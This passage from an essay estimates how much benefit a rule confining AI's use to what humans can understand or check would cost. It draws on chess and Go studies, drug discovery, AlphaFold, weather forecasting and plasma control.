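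The timing of AI's gains and risks may also favour caution. Charles Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's large gains may speed up its risks, because an attacker needs to break only one of them, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. If so, a rule adopted early would sacrifice little benefit while the dangers were already serious. But it wouldn't prevent all of those dangers, because a criminal with a capable model wouldn't follow it.

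The 8% break-even applies to a permanent loss, and the loss from a delay can be much smaller. Suppose a cure arrives ten years late and then helps the same number of people every year for a thousand years. The delay reduces the total benefit by about 1%. The loss is permanent for patients who die in those ten years, though people born later lose nothing. Someone who discounts future benefits by 2% a year would put the loss from the same delay at 18%, and would accept a delay of only about four years to cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

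Slower growth differs from a delay because the gap keeps widening. Benjamin Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year with growth of 2.6%. After 150 years, living standards would be nearly 50 times today's at the higher rate and about 15 times at the lower one. If the rule caused that 0.8-point difference, people would hardly notice it in the first year, but they would be 8% poorer than without the rule after about eleven years and almost 70% poorer after 150. It therefore matters a great deal whether the rule is temporary, because the gap would at least stop growing if people dropped the rule once they knew how to make agents safe.

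### The input that matters most

Changing one input at a time in the laboratory study shows how much each affects the result. When *p* or *h* changes, the other thinking makes up the rest of the project.

| Input changed | From | To | Speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work, *p* (with *h* at 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 78% falls to 5% |
| Human understanding, *h* (with *p* at 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.4 | 89% falls to 51% |
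| Speed-up from tutoring, *T* | 1 | 10 | 67% rises to 96% |
| Speed of AI thinking, *S* | 10 | 1,000 | 72% falls to 67% |

The estimate of lost value depends most on how much physical and institutional work remains. The same is true in weak-link models, where the rule loses the most value when AI would otherwise leave few slow tasks. Speeding up AI's thinking beyond a factor of ten makes little difference as long as a substantial amount of physical work remains, though thinking speed gets far more attention.

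Combining this with the break-even gives a rough test of when a rule is worthwhile. Suppose AI thinks extremely fast, and losing 1% of speed means permanently losing 1% of value. A rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2% is then worthwhile only where physical work takes at least 11 times as long as human understanding. The clinical trial passes this test because physical work takes 16 times as long, but the laboratory study fails because it takes only twice as long.

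## How much of an AI system's knowledge people can learn

The model of a single research project assumed that people can eventually understand any result. If no amount of tutoring can teach people some of what an AI system has learned, the understanding requirement blocks those results permanently. Most of the evidence on this comes from chess and Go, which programs have played better than any human for years. Researchers can score a person's moves in these games before and after they study a program's play.

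### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah expects models to become harder to interpret as they grow more capable, then easier, then harder again. A linear regression is easy to interpret because each coefficient shows how much one input matters. Olah thinks somewhat more capable models are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Stronger models have room for the real concepts. He found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.

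He expects this improvement to end at about human level, where the concepts start to become alien. Those concepts could be the most valuable to learn because nobody knows them yet, but they would also take people the longest to absorb.

Hubinger suspects that clarity declines at the end of the curve only if people inspect AI systems without help. If other AI systems helped, he thinks clarity might keep rising, or at least level off at a high point. That would satisfy the understanding requirement only if the helpers could explain alien concepts in terms a person can follow. Otherwise, the person would just be trusting one AI system's account of another.

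The evidence for the curve is thin. The rising part rests on Olah's experience with models such as image classifiers, and the decline at the end is a guess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, offers a partial test because it plays far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its network, although it was never trained on human games. So a superhuman model can have some concepts that people understand, but finding concepts people already have doesn't teach them anything new.

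### Finding concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and humans don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a vector, a list of weights on the numbers inside the network. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line it had considered. They looked for a vector that scored the chosen line higher at every move, with as few non-zero weights as possible. Suppose the network represented a position with three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 1 in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would score the chosen line 5 and the worse one 3, so whatever the second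 number stands for may be the reason for the choice. For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for a vector that scored the chosen line lower.

The team searched the parts of the network where AlphaZero's games seemed richest compared with human games. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent dimensions and positions from grandmasters' games along 7,857. The difference of about 5% doesn't measure how much AlphaZero knows that people don't, because a dimension may matter a great deal in chess or not at all. The team also focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had presumably learned something about those positions late in its training.

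Most of the vectors this produced were useless for teaching. Some described familiar ideas, and others applied to a single position. The team filtered them in two ways:

- Teachability: the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
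- Novelty: the team tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and again from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

About 17 in every thousand candidates would pass both filters. This 1.7% doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people can learn, because many of the discarded vectors weren't new knowledge. The teachability test also used an AI student, and a person might fail to learn a concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero picks up easily.

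### What four grandmasters learned

The four players were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and afterward tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

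| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player gained 6 points, which would correspond to a score of seven out of sixteen. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

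In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero would first move it further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then bring it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

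This seems to be real learning, but the study has several weaknesses. Any one player's score could easily change by two or three puzzles out of twelve by chance. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. Calculated from the scores, with each concept counted as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that, but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

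Schut and colleagues had no human control group. They compared their AI student with one trained on random positions, but didn't ask any grandmasters to study random AlphaZero positions. They admit that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players, who look for unobvious ideas anyway. They also measured agreement with AlphaZero on puzzles, not whether the players went on to win more games.

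It's also unclear how far the players met the understanding requirement. They could explain individual moves, and one said a surprising queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn. But nobody explained what united the puzzles for a given concept, and the researchers concede that this may not be obvious even from their own examples. They tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle by relating its vector to known ideas such as gaining space, but they warn that their description may not capture its full depth. The players seem to have learned the concepts through practice, without putting them into words.

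The researchers examined the inside of AlphaZero's network to choose which positions to show, but the lessons were lines that AlphaZero had calculated by playing. A strict form of microscope AI would forbid running the model for its answers, which would have made these lessons much harder to write.

However, the study may understate what people can learn. The players had limited time, and the researchers suggest they might have learned more if they had been able to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

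### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from real games and many more players. AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became available to the public in 2017. Professionals now routinely study with them.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's best move. The study used only the first 60 moves of each game because *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) had suggested that most of the learning happens in those moves.

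The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose by about 0.6 percentage points per move after superhuman programs arrived. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this adds up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chances that the player no longer loses in the opening. When both players have improved, neither gains an advantage.

Players also left known sequences earlier. Before 2016, the move that first made a game different from every earlier one was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, such moves improved by about half a point more than other moves, which closed most of the gap. Shin and colleagues think programs encouraged players to explore and exploring made them better, but they say they haven't established this.

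Memorising the programs' moves can't easily account for all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendation. Many players must have learned something general enough to use in positions they had never seen. This is closer to understanding than copying is, though it doesn't show that they could put it into words.

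The grandmaster study had no control group, so its before-and-after comparison can't by itself prove that programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment that had one. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found the largest gains early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. According to the review, move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The two-point gain is larger than the 0.6 points that Shin and colleagues found, but the two teams studied different samples of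 moves and different periods.

The levelling off matters for the understanding requirement. If people had steadily absorbed what the programs know, they should have kept improving for much longer, given how far behind they remain. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, the best human's expected share of wins would be

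1 / (1 + 10^(1,285/400)) ≈ 1/1,600

In practice, a human would lose every game.

This gap comes partly from knowledge and partly from calculation. A program calculates far more positions than a person can, and study wouldn't change that. Schut and colleagues make the same distinction for chess, where a machine's advantage may come from raw computing power, from better reasoning about what people already know, or from knowledge people don't have. A person could learn only the last two.

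Later work suggests that professionals have learned the programs' style better than they have learned to handle the complex positions it produces. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when a single move can affect the fate of several groups of stones across the board. Since 2016, professionals have left more of these situations unresolved than their predecessors did, and now come close to the programs in this respect. But in balanced positions, their error rates still rise through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to limits on human working memory, which is plausible, but they didn't test this explanation.

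Tension isn't a measure of skill, since beginners and even random moves produce a lot of it. It began rising among professionals around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far from superhuman, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation.

Learning from the same few programs may also make play less varied. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, conclude from professional matches between 2003 and 2021 that AI advanced knowledge of the game while reducing diversity. This fits the rise in new moves if players left the old patterns and then converged on the same new ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's choice, and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and pass them on.

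### Findings from scientific models

Researchers can judge what people have learned about chess or Go with a program that plays better than any person, but in science they need an experiment to test whether an idea found inside a model is true.

The substructures that Wong and colleagues extracted from their antibiotic network passed that kind of test, because they led to compounds that worked in the team's experiments. People learned a modest amount, since the substructures didn't reveal the mechanism, but a chemist can use one to design molecules that aren't in any catalogue.

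The concepts that *Glyph* took from clinical data are harder to judge. An association between a concept and later disease helps doctors understand the disease only if it also holds in patients whose records the model never saw. Even then, it might reflect how radiologists write their reports as much as what is happening in the body. Researchers would need a further study to separate the two.

Neither case shows how much people would lose by using what they extracted instead of running the model. A network may rate a compound highly for a reason the known substructures don't capture, and chemists who worked only from the substructures would miss that compound. To measure the loss, researchers could give one team of chemists the substructures and another the full scores, have each team test the same number of compounds, and compare how many active ones they find.

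### Measuring the share that people can learn

The grandmaster and Go studies show that people can learn some of what superhuman systems know, even at the top of fields that humans have studied for centuries. None of them measures what fraction people can learn. That would require comparing people who have studied a model with people who haven't, and both with the model itself:

*share learned* = (*score after studying the model* − *score of a control group*) / (*model's score* − *score of a control group*)

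The grandmasters' scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap with AlphaZero they closed, using their own earlier scores in place of a control group. AlphaZero scores 100% by definition, because its move is the correct answer. The players went from 25% to 47%, so they closed about 29% of the gap. But the researchers had chosen the concepts because an AI student could learn them, so the figure might be very different for positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games.

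A proper experiment could use a model that predicts which compounds kill a bacterium. Researchers would randomly sample compounds that drug developers want to screen, and use laboratory tests to check whose predictions were right. They would randomly assign, say, 90 chemists to three groups. One group would study the concepts that interpretability tools had extracted from the model, another would study the model's predictions without explanations, and a control group would spend the same number of hours on ordinary textbooks and papers. Each chemist would then choose 100 new compounds without help from the model.

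Suppose the control group picked 8 active compounds on average, the group that had studied the concepts picked 20, and the model picked 50. The chemists who had studied the concepts would have learned (20 − 8)/(50 − 8), or 29%, of the model's advantage. If the chemists who saw only predictions did just as well, the interpretability tools would have added nothing.

The chemists should also have to explain their choices, because good guesses alone don't meet the understanding requirement. Other chemists could try to predict new results from those explanations alone. If they failed, the first group would have learned a skill without the required understanding. Repeating the tests after six months would show how much people retained, and varying the hours of study would show whether they levelled off as Go players did or just needed more time.

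Researchers could test Olah's curve by repeating the experiment with increasingly capable models, using new chemists each time. If Olah is right, the share that people learn from the extracted concepts should rise until the models are about as good as expert chemists and then fall. Adding a group with an AI tutor would test Hubinger's reply, because if it is right, that group's share should not fall even with the strongest models.

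## Which fields would lose most

A grandmaster who has learned a concept from AlphaZero can use it in every later game. A weather forecaster needs something else from a model: tomorrow's temperature in thousands of towns, and then the next day's. How much a field would lose under the understanding requirement depends on the form in which AI delivers its value there:

- A short principle, such as a theory or a reason to prefer one policy. People no longer need the model once they have learned it.
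- A finished object, such as a molecule or a material. People need the model to find it but not to use it.
- A separate answer for every case, such as the shape of each protein. People need another answer whenever another case comes up.
- Continuous fast control, as in a robot or a fusion experiment. The value lasts only while the controller is running.

The loss tends to increase down this list, but the order can also depend on whether what the model has learned has a short description and on how good the methods are that people already understand.

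AI may do best in fields where people can learn least from it. Agrawal and colleagues credit Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with three conditions under which AI can help with a scientific design problem: there are too many combinations to try them all, success can be clearly measured, and there is enough real or simulated data. A problem can meet all three even if its solution has no explanation that a person could follow.

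### A drug candidate and its trials

Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and kills half of untreated patients within two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used AI at two stages to find it. One system ranked genes as possible targets, using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes and scientific publications. The team limited the search to kinases, a family of signalling proteins, and favoured those that few people had studied and that a small molecule could reach. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

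A second system then generated molecules to block TNIK. The chemists gave it requirements in terms they understood: the molecule had to form a hydrogen bond at a certain point in TNIK's binding site and fill a water-repelling pocket behind it. The first molecules bound strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. Ren and colleagues report that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to choosing the candidate. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about this figure because it comes from the industry.

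If Insilico could only have learned from its models, the main lesson from the first system would have been to block TNIK. The team could give reasons for this. Earlier research had connected TNIK to several signalling pathways that drive scarring, and when the team broke down the software's scores, it found links to genes already associated with the disease. Chemists could then have designed a blocker by ordinary methods, as others had done before. They would probably have taken longer, and they might never have found this molecule, which the team expects to reach deeper into the pocket than earlier ones.

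Rentosertib's developers had a proposed mechanism before they treated any patients, whereas Stokes and colleagues had to look for halicin's after finding that it worked. Rentosertib's proposed mechanism, blocking TNIK, may explain only part of any benefit, because the drug also inhibits other kinases involved in scarring.

The explanation didn't show that the drug works in people, and the trials take much longer than the search did:

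- Phase I tested safety in 78 healthy volunteers.
- Phase IIa gave 71 patients in China one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity among the rare side effects.
- Phase III began treating patients in September 2026. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives its target as 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

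The phase IIa results are encouraging but weak. According to AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml in those who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo, a difference of about 119 ml. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the margins of error imply that the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 ml.

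In Insilico Medicine's (2026) announcement of the first phase III patient, the trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well. That is at least twice the 18 months in which AI helped to find the molecule, so scientists would have plenty of time to fill any gaps in the explanation before the drug is in general use.

Oettl (2026) says in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. He argues that AI has transformed the choice of molecules and so moved the bottleneck to validation. In the step-by-step model of a project, drug development therefore has a large physical share, so the loss would be small. The loss from the checking requirement would be even smaller, because regulators already demand trials.

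The loss is larger for finished objects that work for reasons nobody can find. Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986 and still disagree about why they work, but engineers build magnets from them. If an AI system had proposed such a material in 1986, a rule that people must understand it before using it would have kept it out of use for 40 years.

### One answer for every protein

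AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. That shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review, reports that structural information existed for 48% of the amino acids in human proteins before AlphaFold, which raised the figure to 76%. The number of human proteins with no such information fell from 5,027 to 29.

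People could learn some principles from such a model. Biologists already knew that if two positions in a chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. When a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at one position, a mutation at the other may make room for it. Someone who inspected AlphaFold might find more rules like this. But nobody has found rules that would let a person work out by hand how a chain of 300 amino acids folds, and a laboratory needs the shape of the particular protein it is studying.

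Explaining every predicted structure would take far too long. If a biologist could explain one in an hour, which is very optimistic, 200 million would take about 100,000 working years. The roughly 20,000 human proteins would take only ten years. Biologists who chose well could therefore explain many of the structures that matter most to medicine, if explanations for them exist.

The looser reading of the rule would save much of the rest. Biologists often use a predicted protein shape to decide which experiment to run, and the experiment then supplies the evidence. In his 2026 talk, Benjamin Jones called AlphaFold a huge achievement but said that drug designers still have many experimental steps left once they know a protein's shape. He expected it to help, but not to make cancer drug discovery ten times faster. Under the strict reading, biologists could not use the shape to choose the experiment,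 so they would lose most of what AlphaFold offers.

### A new forecast every six hours

Weather forecasting needs even more answers, and each is useful for only days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run two systems side by side since 2025. Its Integrated Forecasting System calculates the atmosphere's future state from physical equations. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System was trained on records going back to 1979. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in as input, and 60 steps produce a 15-day forecast.

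The AI system is more accurate on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15% lower for most variables. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier put the gain for rain and snow at half a day to a day, so an AI forecast for six days ahead is about as good as a physics-based one for five or five and a half. The AI system predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km.

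AI forecasts also take much less computing power. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the US weather agency NOAA estimates its AI model makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing resources its physics-based model uses. NOAA could therefore make about 330 AI forecasts with the resources needed for one from the older model, not counting the computing used for training.

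If meteorologists could learn from the AI system but not use its forecasts, they would still have the physics-based system. Nobody follows all the calculations behind a physics-based forecast, but people can state its equations and approximations and explain why they should hold, which is enough to meet the understanding requirement. The public would still get weather forecasts but would lose the AI system's extra accuracy.

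That difference is still worth having. Haiden and Chevallier report that a November 2024 upgrade improved ECMWF's physics-based forecasts outside the tropics by several percent, the largest gain in its upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. By this rough comparison, giving up the AI system would reduce accuracy at least as much as undoing that upgrade.

Forecasting centres would need physics-based models even without the rule. Jacobs quotes a NOAA official as saying that the agency's AI models owe much of their gain in skill to training on analyses of past weather. The older physics-based systems produced most of these analyses. ECMWF also considers its physics-based system indispensable for fine detail and for the interactions between atmosphere, ocean and ice.

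Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check, because meteorologists learn within days whether each one was right. Such checks showed that one AI system underestimates the strength of cyclones. But people have to act on a storm warning before they can check it. A requirement to check AI output can therefore work here only if a system's past record counts in place of a test of each forecast, and that record is a weaker guide to rare storms than to ordinary weather.

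### Control too fast for people

In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center showed that a neural network could shape and hold the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. The plasma is so hot that magnetic fields have to keep it away from the walls. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. On the real machine, it read the sensors and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

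A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, and in that time the network makes 2,000 rounds of adjustments. If people had to approve or explain each one, the plasma would be gone before they had read the first. But the understanding requirement applies to the knowledge behind the adjustments, and engineers already had controllers that they could explain. A simple one measures how far the plasma has drifted and corrects in proportion:

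*change in voltage* = *K* × (*target position* − *measured position*)

The engineer chooses *K*. If *K* is too small, the plasma drifts away, and if it is too large, the correction overshoots. The rule fits on one line, and having a computer apply it 10,000 times a second doesn't violate the requirement that humans understand it.

Engineers could study the network for patterns to add to conventional controllers. They might notice, for example, that the network always strengthens one pair of coils just before it stretches the plasma into an unusual shape. If that explained most of its success, a conventional controller could recover most of the benefit, so speed alone would not make a field lose much.

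The loss is greater when the controller must handle a wide variety of objects. A household robot has to pick up wet glasses, tangled cables and half-open bags of flour. Engineers can explain how tightly to grip a known object, but they have never managed to write rules for everything in a kitchen. If a network learned to handle all of it and nobody could explain what it had learned, the understanding requirement would bar the robot from using it. Hubinger was right that microscope AI is mostly unsuited to such low-level decisions.

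Control engineering would also lose something under the checking requirement. Engineers can test a controller thousands of times in a simulator and then on the machine, but they can't test every situation it will encounter. They would have to limit the controller to conditions like those in the tests and keep a simpler one ready to take over. This is sensible for a fusion reactor, but a robot that could work only in familiar kitchens would be much less useful.

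### Strategy, policy and basic theory

In some fields, a few decisions or ideas account for most of the value, as Hubinger says of high-level decisions. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan of how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A defendant's appearance predicted the decision well, but nobody knew which features mattered. The researchers used an algorithm to alter mug shots so that the predicted chance of release rose, then asked people how the altered photographs differed from the originals. The two features that stood out were how well-groomed the defendants were and how full their faces were.

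A court could act on this finding without running the model again, for example by keeping photographs away from judges. The researchers would first need to confirm that the features really influence decisions, but the lesson fits in one sentence. If the court instead wanted predictions about individual defendants, it would need to run the same model for every case, and limiting the benefits to what humans can understand would lose far more.

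AI can help theorists in a similar way. Agrawal and colleagues also describe work by Mullainathan and Rambachan in which an algorithm searches for choices that contradict expected utility theory, a standard account of how rational people choose between risky options. A theorist needs only a few good counterexamples, and each is easy to grasp because the theory shows what people should have chosen instead.

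The loss in these fields is small partly because AI has so far contributed less to them. Agrawal and colleagues argue that human judgement matters most where data are sparse, and Oettl judged in April 2026 that AI could not yet derive general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911. Both assessments could soon be out of date. If AI began to produce major theories, people would have more to learn, but a theory that nobody could explain would be of little use to physicists who wanted to build on it.

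A strategy could be harder to explain than a theory. The advice to open talks with a rival before a certain date is short, but the reasons for it might involve hundreds of small judgements about people and timing. A government that acted only on reasons it could follow might reject good advice. It also couldn't test the advice first, because it can't run a controlled trial of a treaty. Its officials would have to verify the advice by following the argument, which would take about as much work as understanding it.

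### Is a published table human knowledge?

Google DeepMind and its partners have already run AlphaFold on most known proteins and published the results in a database. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* puts the database at more than 214 million structures. Anyone can look up an entry without running the model. It is hard to say whether a biologist who does so is using human knowledge or an unexplained AI answer.

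The approval rule allows the table once someone with the authority to publish it has done so, even if that person has never looked at any of the structures.

The checking requirement allows the table only if testing a sample is good enough. *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* describes a set of 3,085 predictions paired with structures determined by experiment, about one for every 70,000 entries in the database. If researchers tested 3,000 entries drawn at random and found none badly wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand were. That would still allow up to 214,000 badly wrong entries. Laboratories also don't choose proteins at random, since some are much easier to study than others.

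For each structure it predicts, AlphaFold also estimates the uncertainty for every pair of positions in the protein. Biologists can use these estimates to decide which structures to test first, but somebody has to check the estimates against experiments too, because they also come from AlphaFold. A sensible rule would let biologists browse all the predictions but require a separate test of any structure on which a patient's safety depended.

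The understanding requirement rules out the table as a whole. People can read any entry, but nobody can explain why most of the proteins have the shapes listed. AlphaFold has predicted many other structures correctly, which is a reason to trust the table, but that record doesn't explain why a protein folds the way it does. If evidence of reliability counted as understanding, the requirement would be no stricter than requiring people to check the AI's results.

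Biologists often can't explain why a protein folds the way it does, but they use structures that laboratories determine with X-rays because they trust the measurements. A requirement that people understand knowledge before using it, if applied only to knowledge from AI, could allow a structure from a laboratory and forbid the same structure from AlphaFold. Supporters of the requirement can reply that measurements come from the protein itself and predictions don't, but that is a reason to check predictions by measurement rather than to require that people understand them.

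Under the requirement, the table becomes human knowledge one entry at a time. If a biologist sees that a protein folds around a cluster of water-repelling amino acids, explains why those hold it together, and predicts which mutation would break it apart, that protein's entry meets the requirement. On Bird's account of knowledge, by contrast, the scientific community may already know what the table contains, even if nobody can explain it.

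The table would also go out of date if a society kept it but stopped running the model. The structures published in 2022 were based on protein sequences from April 2021. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the table's 20,504 full-length human structures, or 3%, conflicted with the sequences on record in June 2025. Without the model, biologists would have to correct these by experiment, and they would have no predictions for proteins discovered later.

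### Writing down what the model has learned

People can recover part of the loss by putting what they learn from an AI model into conventional programs or better physical models. Weather forecasters, for example, could find conditions in which the AI system does better than the physics-based one, work out what the equations leave out, correct them, and test the new version on fresh forecasts. ECMWF's advisory committee has already noted that the AI system is better at predicting temperatures near the ground in calm winter weather. This might lead meteorologists to a mistake in how the physical model treats cold air close to the surface.

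The benefit they recover is

*share recovered* = (*old error* − *new error*) / (*old error* − *AI error*)

If the physical model's error is 100, the AI system's is 90 and the corrected physical model's is 96, the correction recovers 40% of the AI system's advantage.

Physics-based models also improve without help from AI, but this doesn't necessarily close the gap with AI models. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based and AI systems on the same day in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The new physics-based version treats heavy rain and sea ice more realistically, but the AI version still predicts waves several days ahead substantially better and matches observed snow cover more closely.

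How much of a model's advantage people can recover depends on whether that advantage has a short description. A multiplication table up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million entries, but a child can learn the rule that generates it. A telephone directory has no such rule, so anyone who wants its contents has to keep the whole book. Suppose the best rule extracted from a model recovers half of its advantage, and each further rule recovers half of what is left. Five rules then recover 97%. If the advantage is instead spread evenly over a million small adjustments, and each rule captures one of them, five rules recover 0.0005%.

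Even when people have a short explanation of how something works, they may still need a model whose shortcuts they don't understand to get the answer. Chemists, for example, can write down the physical laws that govern the atoms in a protein and explain in general why a chain settles into a stable shape. But calculating the shape of a large protein directly from those laws takes an enormous amount of computing, which is why AlphaFold was such an advance.

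Translating a whole network into readable code, as Olah imagines, would help only if people could explain why the code gives the right answers.

### The fields compared

The ratings in the table are the author's judgement, not measurements. They show how much of AI's benefit each field would lose under a rule limiting it to what humans can understand. Low means less than a quarter, moderate a quarter to a half, and high more than half. The ratings assume that unexplained results may guide research, which is the looser reading of the rule, and that a tested sample or a past record counts as checking. The table leaves out mathematics and software because AI output there has already multiplied, with little physical work to slow it.

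| Field | Form of value | Share of work that is physical | Loss under an understanding requirement | Loss under a checking requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | Short principle | Small for devising a theory, often large for testing it | Low | Low | Theorists need to understand a theory to build on it, and they would test it anyway. |
| Strategy and policy | A few decisions | Small, though institutions are slow | Low, if the reasons are short | Low, if the reasons are short | People have time to study a few decisions. They can rarely test them in advance, so checking means following the argument. |
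| Drug candidates | Finished object | Large | Low | Low | Trials take years and already serve as checks, and scientists can look for the mechanism meanwhile. The strict reading would raise the first rating to moderate. |
| Materials | Finished object | Large | Moderate | Low | Laboratories have to make and measure a material anyway, but some useful ones may go unexplained for decades. |
| Protein structure | Separate answer for every case | Small for predicting, large for confirming | Moderate | Low | Predictions can still guide experiments, but nobody could rely on most of them directly. The strict reading would raise the first rating to high. |
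| Weather forecasting | Separate answer for every case | Small, apart from collecting observations | High, but of a modest gain | Low | People could use only the lessons they managed to put into physical models. Those models are already good, and forecasts are quick to check. |
| Plasma control | Continuous fast control | Large for building the machine, none for each decision | Moderate | Low | Engineers have controllers they can explain and could improve them, and they can test a network in a simulator first. |
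| General-purpose robots | Continuous fast control | Large, but the robot does it | High | Moderate | Nobody has written rules for such varied work, and tests can't cover every situation. |

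## What limits research where AI output has already multiplied

Mathematics and most software development involve little physical work, and AI output in both rose steeply in 2026. If checking or understanding limits research once ideas are easy to produce, that limit should appear first in these fields.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because one family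 can answer several problems and OpenAI may have left out minor successes.

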